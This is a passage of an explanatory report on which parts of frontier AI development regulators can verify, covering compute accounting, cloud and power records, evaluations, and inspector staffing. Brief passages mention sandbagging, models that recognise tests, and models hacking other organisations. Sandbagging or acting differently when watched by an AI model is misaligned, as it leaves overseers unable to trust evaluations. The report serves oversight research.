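# Regulatory inspection of verifiable and hard-to-verify parts of AI development

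## Which parts of AI development a regulator can check

Regulatory inspection of AI development is how a public authority finds out what companies that train advanced AI models have done and whether their statements about it are true. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Duties of this kind may concern things an official can count, such as the computing power used to train a model, or things an official can only judge, such as whether a company looked hard enough for dangerous behaviour before release. An authority with few inspectors has to choose where to send them, and that choice depends first on what an inspection can settle.

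### Parties and terms

A developer is a company that trains advanced AI models and is subject to the rules. The regulator is the public body that enforces them. A third-party auditor is an independent firm or institute that examines the developer's work. A component is a part of AI development that a rule can address, such as training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), test results or safety research. Safety work is the testing, safeguards, security and research meant to make a model less likely to cause harm.

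A report is a developer's statement about its own work, made to the regulator or the public. In an inspection, the regulator checks whether a report is true or whether the developer met a duty. An audit is the same kind of check by a third party. In a model evaluation, evaluators give the model questions or tasks and record what it does, which tells them about the model and only indirectly about the company. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish "assessment", the evaluation of AI systems, from "verification", the checking of claims about them.

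EU law separates requesting information from a developer from evaluating its model. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can formally request information and fine the developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The answer is still the developer's own report. If it is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

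### How small the inspecting bodies are

The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave those figures in a parliamentary reply quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 by including the unit for regulation and compliance, and reports that about 40 more posts are expected in 2027. The 38 additional people reported in AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) are probably much the same expansion. It would bring the two units to about 110 people, while the organisation Pour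 Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

The Office's first formal requests, sent on 29 August 2026, already show the workload. One batch went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The 71 staff amount to little more than two officials per company, and this check only covers whether a document exists.

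The American body, part of the Commerce Department, has less money and no power to compel anyone. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that this had not changed in three fiscal years. The slides in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) give a slightly higher figure of $11.0 million and a request for $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. AP reported that in November 2026 the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing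 its research. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had reported a plan to move three of its senior officials.

The UK AI Security Institute is the best funded of these bodies for its purpose, and it reports having more than 100 technical staff. AP puts its budget at about eight times the American centre's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times, so the British budget should be between $60 million and $80 million a year. Neither institution has direct regulatory powers, and both evaluate models mainly because developers agree to let them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. These evaluations are useful, but they are not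 inspections. Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office can require answers and penalise false ones.

### Five questions that define verifiability

A component of AI development is verifiable if an inspector can establish the truth about it at modest cost and with few errors. Whether a component qualifies depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does the quantity have a definition that the developer and the inspector would apply in the same way?
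2. Does evidence of it exist?
3. What does a check cost in money, staff time and expertise?
4. How often is the check wrong?
5. Can the inspector carry it out without trusting the developer?

Training compute is clearly defined. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the AI Act uses this measure to set a compute threshold above which legal duties apply. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is treated as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise. Safety work has no comparable unit. A developer and an inspector could agree on the hours spent, the number of staff and the number of papers published, yet still disagree about how much safety work took place.

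Large-scale AI training needs chips, buildings and power, which are all easier to monitor than data or algorithms, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. A model's inner workings are much harder to check. The Board writes that techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to verify them reliably for anyone else, and that many properties of a model are hard to verify even for the company that built it. More access does not help an inspector when the company does not have the evidence either. Research is between these two in difficulty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so there is often a paper trail, although they did not keep it with an inspector in mind.

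Some checks cost much more than others. A regulator can confirm roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to trusted servers, since no signal travels faster than light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. On-site inspectors are more expensive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes following this precedent at AI companies. Placing two inspectors at each of ten developers would take 20 of the AI Office's 71 enforcement staff, leaving 51 for all other enforcement work, including oversight of other developers.

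An inspection can miss a real violation or report one that doesn't exist, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each happens. Ansari cites classifiers that recognise AI training from signals such as power draw and network traffic with 95% accuracy. Suppose this meant that they flag 95% of training runs (the detection rate) and 5% of other jobs (the false-alarm rate). If a regulator screened 1,000 computing jobs, of which 20 were undeclared training runs, the classifier would flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 of the other 980. Fewer than three in ten flags would be correct. An inspector could still use such a tool to decide where to look, but a flag would not be enough to justify a fine. The 95% figure also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against a developer who disguises the work. Ansari reports that no published study gives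 false-alarm rates for detection from power consumption alone.

Otherwise sound checks tend to fail when they depend on trusting the developer. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the United States (under an executive order since revoked) all came to rely on compute figures reported by developers, and that none set up an independent technical way to confirm them. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, an inspector must confirm that the declared uses of computing power were as described and had the required properties, and that there were no undeclared uses. Confirming the latter means accounting for all activity at known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. Inspectors can check declared uses by comparing the developer's statement with records, but they have to search for undeclared ones, and a search that finds nothing may have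 missed something.

### Observable and verifiable

Economists who study contracts call a fact observable when the parties to the contract can see it, and verifiable when one of them can prove it to a court. A client may see that a consultant's work was careless but be unable to prove it to a judge, who did not see the work being done and has no agreed standard for assessing it. People therefore base contracts on cruder facts that a court can establish, such as a delivery date, even when everyone involved cares more about quality.

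The staff who run a developer's safety test usually know whether they did it carefully, but the regulator does not. The regulator can learn some of this through interviews and whistleblowers. The Commission may interview company staff during investigations, and it has opened a confidential reporting tool, as AP reported. To impose a penalty, however, an official must also prove that the test was careless. Even a resident inspector who watched a team rush through its tests would have to persuade a court that the rush broke a rule.

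Writers on AI governance use "verification" more loosely than economists do. Scher uses it for any method that could make one party justifiably more confident that another is following the rules. This may include even lie detectors. Scientists have not established their reliability as screening tools, but Scher thinks weak signals could still prompt a closer look. A regulator therefore could not necessarily fine anyone on the basis of something these writers call verifiable.

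A legislator can narrow the gap by choosing what a regulator has to prove. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of a substantive violation, and that the rules can also make refusal itself a violation. The Commission's power to fine a developer for an incomplete answer works on the same principle. It is much easier to prove in court that a document was missing than that a safety programme was poor.

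### The components graded

The table applies the five questions to nine components. It assumes that a domestic regulator has legal powers and knows who the developer is, which makes inspection easier than it would be between rival states. Few error rates have been published, so the grades are judgements rather than measurements. A component is hard to verify if inspecting it is costly, if inspections are often wrong, or if there is no agreed standard of compliance.

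| Component | Definition | Evidence | Cost of a check | Risk of error | Without trusting the developer? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Clear | Buildings, power supply, purchase records | Low to moderate | Low for large sites, high for small hidden ones | Largely | Verifiable |
| Training compute | Clear, with disputes at the edges | Chip-hours, billing records, power use | Low | Low for a large declared run | Partly, through cloud providers | Verifiable |
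| Spending | Clear in total, disputed by purpose | Accounts, invoices, payroll | Low | Low for totals, high for the share spent on safety | Largely, through financial auditors | Verifiable in total only |
| Training data | Partial | Files and logs | High | High for omissions | No | Hard to verify |
| Test results | Clear for the score, not for the quality of the test | Test logs, repeat runs | Moderate | Low for the score, high for its meaning | Partly, if the inspector repeats the test | Mixed |
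| Safeguards in use | Partial | The product itself, internal logs | Moderate | Flaws are provable, their absence is not | Partly | Mixed |
| Security | Partial | Access records, trial break-ins | High | Flaws are provable, their absence is not | Partly | Mixed, leaning hard |
| Safety research | None agreed | Code, papers, experiment logs | High | High | No | Hard to verify |
| Internal use of models | Partial | Logs that the developer holds | High | High | No | Hard to verify |

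Several rows contain both an easy question and a hard one. An official can quickly see whether a developer has published a summary of its training data, but it is harder to tell whether the summary leaves something out, because data is easy to copy and a missing file may not be noticeable. Accountants can confirm what a developer paid for chips and salaries. In the United States, chief executives already certify their companies' financial reports each quarter under threat of criminal penalties, and Scher would adapt this model for research. It is harder to check how much of the spending went to safety, because an engineer may work on a safety filter in the morning and on making the product faster in the afternoon, and the company decides how to classify the salary.

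For safeguards and security, it is generally easier to establish failure than success. An outside body with enough skill can show that a safeguard fails. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published documentation for its GPT-5.6 model, and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, both list multiple vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. If an outside body tries for a month and finds nothing, it knows only that the safeguard withstood a month of its own efforts, and a better-resourced attacker might still get through.

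Internal use of models is the hardest part of AI development to check, or close to it. Running an existing model takes relatively few chips, so the physical traces that reveal a large training run are mostly absent, and an inspector has to rely on the developer's own logs. Many companies already run automated classifiers over the use of their models. Scher thinks adding another prohibited category would be fairly easy, but proving to an outside inspector that the monitoring covers everything would be hard. In July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, in Anthropic's case during testing. Such events happen before or apart from any public release, so a regulator that checks only released products would miss them.

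### Where the studies of verification disagree

Most detailed work on checking AI development concerns agreements between states. A domestic regulator can use the same methods, but the estimates of how hard checking is often do not apply to it, which explains much of the disagreement about what a regulator can check.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates rules on what happens inside data centres as not verifiable if implemented today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of computing power, and its division between training and use, among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. The paper's rating rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over many small sites at little loss, that algorithms improve fast, and that the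 rules must cover even secret military and intelligence uses. The Board's assessment includes audits by people, which need some access and some trust. A regulator can get that access by law from a company in its own jurisdiction and does not have to protect a rival army's secrets, so the Board's assessment of compute is the better guide for it.

The conflict over training data is harder to reconcile. The Board also lists the origin of training data among the things that can be verified now or soon, but Scher writes that methods for proving which data went into a model need further research before they can be used. Ansari grades 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative, and places cryptographic proof of training in the class that still requires research and development. In such a proof, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and a checker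 replays selected stretches to see whether the stated data and method lead from one snapshot to the next. Scher and Ansari's more cautious assessment deserves more weight because they discuss specific techniques and what each lacks, whereas the Board's brief only lists the item.

Estimates for purpose-built hardware vary the most. Ansari cites 18 months to 4 years to develop chips that count their own operations in a tamper-resistant way, and 4 more years for them to spread widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Harack and colleagues hope for workable verification within a few years, but one of their schemes would not have to wait for new AI chips because it relies on narrow-purpose devices installed in data centres and a jointly checked facility for confidential computations. Expert estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranged from two years and tens of millions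 of dollars to "total impossibility".

Baker and colleagues take an intermediate position. They describe six layers of verification: security features on the chip, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that any one layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. But they expect that the layers that rely on hardware could be circumvented until research advances substantially. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

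These assessments are expert judgements about tools, many of which nobody has built. Baker and colleagues drew on the literature and 18 interviews, Ansari reviewed publications, and Scher describes the ranking of his 28 mechanisms as informal. Still, there is considerable agreement on which tools are available now. Ansari classes cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring and site inspection as currently deployable, and Scher includes interviews and whistleblowers among the methods that are straightforward to introduce. A domestic regulator can start with these without waiting for the advanced hardware, which matters most where the parties cannot send each other inspectors they trust. Each of the available methods has a known gap. Billing records, for instance, do not cover computing that the developer does on its own premises.

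### When a test was run but may not have been good

If a rule requires developers to test, before release, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an inspector can readily check whether they ran the test. The inspector can examine the dated logs, the questions and the score, and can ask for the test to be run again. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a way to do this confidentially on recent chips. Both sides review the code, the developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and neither learns anything about the other's contribution beyond the final result.

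Suppose two developers each report that their model answered 30% of the questions correctly. One spent three weeks trying to get the model's best performance, using extra training on the subject, search tools and many attempts at each question. The other entered the questions once. Both reports are true, but the 30% means something different in each. An inspector who reads the full logs can see the difference in effort, but can't tell how much effort would have been enough, because the field has no agreed standard. Scher writes that it is not currently feasible to put an upper bound on what an AI system can do, and that evaluation techniques do not yet work reliably on models that increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, as an open-ended problem in evaluation.

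The claim that a test was run easily passes the five questions, but the claim that it was a good test fails those on definition and error, and more access does not fix either failure. Baker and colleagues concede a more basic limit, which is that even solid proof that a model scored below some level on a particular risk test does not show whether the rule behind the test addresses the danger lawmakers had in mind.

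A regulator with its own evaluators can judge a developer's testing somewhat better. If its evaluators get a model to score 70% where the developer reported 30%, they have strong evidence that the developer's test was weak. They learn much less if they also get 30%, since both teams may have missed the same thing. The regulator could instead require a certain level of effort, such as a minimum number of days of testing, a list of tools or an independent tester. It can check each of these requirements, but a developer can meet them all and still run a poor test.

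### When code is readable but its purpose is in dispute

Code seems easier to check, because the evidence is complete. If a developer must give an inspector its research code, the inspector can read every line, or have an AI system read it and report only what bears on compliance, as Scher suggests for a regime that restricts capability research. Scher sees practical difficulties in making sure that the review happens every time it should and that nobody can fool the AI reviewer. Better engineering may reduce both difficulties.

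The larger problem is classifying research as safety or capability work, because one project can be both. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully lets the developer tell the model to refuse dangerous requests, which is safety work. It also makes the model more useful to paying customers, which is capability work. The developer's safety and product teams may both want the method, and the code is the same for both. Scher's paper leaves open where the boundary of restricted research should run, and he acknowledges that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. He proposes that researchers register their plans in advance. The regulator would then have to classify each project before the work began, when the least is known about its effects.

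Measuring computing power does not solve this problem. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of them needed fewer than the equivalent of eight high-end chips to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. That is one ten-thousandth of the AI Act's threshold. An inspector would not be able to pick out experiments of that size from the ordinary activity of any large developer, whether they served safety or capability.

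A rule requiring developers to devote a fixed share of their research to safety would be hard to check. Even if an inspector could read everything, the inspector and the developer might still disagree about what the share was. The developer would have a strong incentive to describe borderline projects as safety research, and in many cases the description would be partly true.

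## Training compute as the component that is easiest to check

An inspector can count the operations in a training run without judging what the run was for or how well it was carried out. This is a large part of why the EU uses training compute to decide which models are subject to the heaviest duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this choice. Its most important claims for an inspector are that a developer can work out the figure before releasing the model, that outsiders can check it, and that it rises with the model's capability and therefore with the harm the model could do. How far these claims hold depends on how the operations are counted.

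### One training run, counted twice

Take an invented language model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 15 trillion tokens of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to predict what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. So

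training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

or 3.6 times the AI Act's threshold. The formula leaves out some work, such as the extra operations that long texts need, but the error is usually small. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission, tried it on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model of almost the same size. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active ones count.

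The other method calculates training compute from the hardware alone. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, the share of peak speed they achieved in practice. If the developer used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion (roughly 10^15) operations per second, at 40% utilisation, the chips would together perform about 6.3 × 10^18 operations per second. They would need about 66 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

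The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. That tolerance makes no difference to the invented run, but a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used slightly more than 10^25 without breaking the rules on estimation. Erben and colleagues would require both figures so that one can be checked against the other. The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 pairs of estimates.

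Now suppose the developer wants to stay under the threshold and reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the true figure. An inspector who knows that 16,000 chips ran for 66 days can work out that the reported total implies 10% utilisation, whereas language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60%. The developer would have to explain the discrepancy. But if the true figure were 1.2 × 10^25 and the developer reported 9 × 10^24, the implied utilisation would only drop from 40% to 30%, which is still within the typical range. The comparison therefore detects only large understatements, and a developer whose model is just over the threshold needs only a small one.

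A developer can also understate the tokens in one calculation and the chip-hours in the other so that the two results agree. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a developer's own figures will not expose this kind of fraud, so the inspector needs records kept by someone other than the developer.

### Cloud, power and purchase records

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own record of how many the developer used and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit for export controls in which the provider calculates each customer's compute from its allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics, using the same hardware formula. For the invented run, the provider should find about 25 million chip-hours. At $1.80 per chip-hour, a price that Heim and Koessler assume and call rather optimistic, the bill would be about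 $45 million. To hide most of that, the developer would need the provider to falsify its accounts. The provider does not have to see the model or its training data, which Heim and Koessler consider a major advantage of compute over other measures.

Checking training compute through cloud records has gaps. According to Erben and colleagues, the records generally give an upper limit on what a customer could have computed, because the provider may not know how fully the customer used the chips. A determined developer can split its training among several providers, and the check is less useful when the cloud provider and the developer belong to the same company. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand data from cloud providers. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily request the records from their providers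 and submit them as proof. This looks like the most practical option for now, because it needs no new powers and a developer that declines to ask draws attention to itself.

A developer that owns its data centre still has to buy electricity. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the invented run draws a steady 22 megawatts or so for 66 days. An electricity company's records can confirm that load and when it began and ended. They can't confirm the number of operations, because power also depends on the energy each operation takes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) also warns that a dummy workload can produce the same power pattern as training.

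Finer measurements do better, at least in the laboratory. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing to AI chips with an external sensor and fitted a monitor to the pattern of permitted work. The monitor caught all 188 training episodes that Kimpson had hidden among declared work, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate an inspector would get nearly three false alarms a day. The monitor can also miss hidden training, without any sign of a fault, if the operator was secretly training a model when the inspector first recorded "normal" work.

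Chip purchase records show which companies could have trained a large model. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. The hypothetical training run would use less than 5% of that many chips for about two months. Inspectors can therefore use purchase records to decide which companies to inspect, but not to confirm that a company with that many chips has declared all its training runs.

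Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system meant to close this gap. It has three parts:

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory, in a form the owner cannot quietly alter.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspector and the developer then check, without exposing trade secrets, that retraining from the transcript would produce the saved copies.
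3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

The inspector only needs to examine a random sample of chips. If 16,000 of a company's 350,000 chips took part in an undeclared run, and the log of any one of them would reveal it, a sample of about 65 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 16,000. The system does not exist, however. Shavit describes it as a high-level design with unsolved technical problems, and many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold when he wrote lacked the necessary security features. The system would also cover only large runs, and once someone has trained a model, they can copy it without being detected.

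For now, outsiders can check a large declared training run quite well, but an undeclared one much less well. Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for undeclared runs by investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, although a better algorithm would produce the same pattern.

### What belongs in the total

Heim and Koessler claim that training compute can be measured before a model is released, which is plausible for a single long run. Training a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips and costs many millions of dollars, so developers calculate the total compute in advance. Erben and colleagues think developers have a reliable estimate between a few days and two weeks before the main training begins. Capability tests can't be run that early because there is no model to test yet.

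Developers now build models in several stages and often out of other models, and there is no obvious rule for which compute to count. The choice of rule can greatly change the total for distillation, in which a small model learns by imitating the outputs of a large one. Suppose the invented developer uses its 400-billion-parameter model to teach a 50-billion-parameter model over the same 15 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the large model forwards over the same text, at two operations per parameter for each token, takes another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

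| What the developer counts for the small model | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 4.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Its own training and the running of the large model | 1.65 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Both of these and the training of the large model | 5.25 × 10^25 | Yes |

The Commission's guidelines explicitly exclude the compute used to train the large model. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which seems to include the compute used to run the large model. Erben and colleagues would also count the compute used to run it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything the developer spent on the project, including training the large model and discarded attempts. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than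 $6 million for its V3 model but left out the cost of the stronger model from which V3 had partly learned.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, causes a similar dispute. The Commission wants developers to count the compute used to generate it, including any samples they discard, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten would count all 100. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt. Erben and colleagues would rather leave out all reusable synthetic data because it is hard to tell which model wrote a text, though they acknowledge that the preamble to the AI Act suggests counting it. Merged models raise a similar question. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one larger model, the total could be counted as either 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, and they admit that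 a developer could use that rule to hide compute.

Heim and Koessler reply that the exact method is not critical, because the compute used in leading training runs grows about fourfold a year. This answers a discrepancy of 30% or even a factor of two, but not the one in the table, where the highest total is almost 12 times the lowest. A better reply is that a regulator can end a dispute about accounting by publishing a rule. The rule may be somewhat arbitrary, but developers and inspectors can then apply it in the same way. Nobody has yet produced a rule for judging the quality of safety research that can be applied as consistently.

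Exemptions, however, make training compute harder to check, because chip logs record the total amount of work and not its purpose. An inspector who wants to confirm that a developer excluded the right operations has to rely on the developer's own breakdown. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, so that the count does not discourage them, and would ask for an auditable justification. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques because they are often hard to separate from techniques that improve capability. For a regulator with few inspectors, the argument against exemption is stronger, because exempting safety techniques would extend the dispute over what counts as safety research to the one figure it had not affected. The Commission's exclusion of model evaluations is less of a problem, since an evaluation normally does not change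 the model.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

The claim that compute tracks danger needs the most defence. It starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's errors in predicting text fall as training compute grows. Models that predict text better also tend to do better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails in an important role. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

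Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argued in a critique written with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter that the links are weakening. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers have since put much more compute into post-training, which includes teaching the model to reason step by step. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions where GPT-4o had scored 48%, after extra training that probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. This comparison is rough, because outsiders cannot be sure that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also had more time to work on each question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a clearer case, went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during post-training that used a fifth as much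 compute as pre-training.

Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, it would grow from a tenth of pre-training compute to the same amount within three to five months, after which the supply of chips would slow its growth. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because the later stages usually added around 1%. That was reasonable in 2024, but Erben and colleagues already put the post-training share for DeepSeek's R1 at about 20%.

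The EU's definition counts post-training compute. However, an operation used for reasoning training can add much more capability than one used for pre-training, and the total counts them equally. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They suggest that a regulator could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. They also expect such enhancements to improve most models, so that those with far more pre-training stay ahead. This is plausible among large developers that use similar methods, but less convincing for a small model that has learned from a large one.

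Inference, the running of a finished model, is harder to check than training. A model can often solve a more difficult task if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts, and tools such as web search and coding environments also help without more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts. None of the compute thresholds it reviews attaches a duty to inference. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) proposes that regulators also monitor inference compute, data and new algorithms. But inference can run on a few chips at a time and in many locations, so a regulator that counted it too would lose much of the ease of checking training compute alone.

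Better algorithms also weaken the link between compute and capability, because they reduce the compute that a given capability requires. A much-cited 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues is that the compute needed for a fixed level of language model performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. After two years, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^24 at the slow end of that range, 1.3 × 10^24 at the central estimate and less than 4 × 10^23 at the fast end. The estimate is also no longer recent. Erben and colleagues think that training compute has grown faster than algorithms have improved, but they stress the uncertainty, because the experiments needed to settle the question at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive.

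Regulators can update the compute threshold, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on its purpose. To cover every model that has reached a fixed level of danger, lawmakers have to lower it as algorithms improve, and it will soon cover a very large number of models. To cover only the most advanced models of the day, they have to raise it as developers use more compute. Erben and colleagues favour the second aim and recommend 10^26 FLOP. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. The AI Office's evaluation unit of 36 people would have between one and two staff per model at the low end, while at the high end the threshold would do little to limit how many models regulators have to examine.

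### A filter or a measure of danger

Regulators can use training compute as a filter to decide which developers have further duties, such as notifying the authorities and testing their models. They can also use it as a measure of danger to decide which safeguards a model needs or whether the developer may release it. The objections to relying on compute affect these two uses very differently.

A filter only has to be right often enough to save work, provided that someone can correct its mistakes. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and only then carries out a full assessment of the ecological risk.

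Even a perfect count of training compute does not measure how dangerous a model is. The invented model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP whether or not its developer removed instructions for making weapons from the training data, and whether it refuses dangerous requests or answers them. Some specialised models can also be dangerous with much less compute. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for biology generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and that their capabilities depend much more on data quality. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute thresholds should not set the conditions for allowing a risky activity.

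Sources disagree about compute thresholds less than the criticism suggests, because even the more cautious ones would use compute to help select models for scrutiny. Heim and Koessler want it to serve as an initial filter, with evaluations of a model's capabilities determining which safeguards it needs. Epoch AI and its co-authors expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most compute, and they still see a role for the figure in choosing which models to examine. *Beyond Training* calls compute thresholds a useful pre-screen. However, the filter now misses more models, mostly small models that have learned from large ones and models that gain much of their ability from inference. The Commission can designate such models individually, but it first has to find out about them, and a compute report will not help it do that.

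### Selecting companies by their spending

If a compute threshold misses models because developers spread the work over many models and stages, a regulator could select companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Their proposal would place duties on the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, and a company's annual spending on AI research and development could trigger those duties.

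Applying the threshold to companies rather than individual models avoids most of the accounting disputes. A company above the threshold would have the same duties however it divided its compute between pre-training, distillation and synthetic data, and the regulator would not have to decide whether an updated model was a new one. The duties could also cover work that never leads to a release, including the internal use of models. Financial auditors already examine the accounts of large companies.

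But the auditors confirm only total spending. The share that went to AI research is as open to dispute as the share that went to safety, especially at a company that also runs a search engine or a cloud business. This probably matters a lot for a company close to the threshold, but little for one that is far above it however its spending is classified.

The larger weakness is that a spending threshold and a compute threshold cover different companies. Suppose the spending threshold were $1 billion a year. The hypothetical training run, which costs about $45 million in chip rental, would put its model well above the AI Act's compute threshold, but the company could do more than 20 such runs in a year before rental alone took it over the spending threshold. A small company that has an unusually efficient method, or that builds on a powerful model released by someone else, would also escape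 the spending threshold. Caputo expects more companies to produce leading models if pre-training on a huge scale stops being the main way to make them. There would then be more companies of this kind.

Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger duties. Their cost threshold applies to a model, but the same reasoning applies to a company's annual budget. A developer that tries to keep one figure low will often raise the other, because machine-written text is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written text is expensive but takes none. A cost threshold also helps when a developer buys outputs from another company's model, because the developer has the invoice but may not know how much compute produced the outputs.

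## How often a regulator must inspect: the basic audit model

A regulator does not have to check every compute report, even when each check is easy. Each inspection takes staff from other work, and the threat of one may be enough to keep a developer honest. Economists have a standard model of how strong that threat has to be. It assumes that a developer breaks a rule whenever it expects to profit from doing so. Many developers would not do this, but a regulator has to plan for those that would.

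### The deterrence condition

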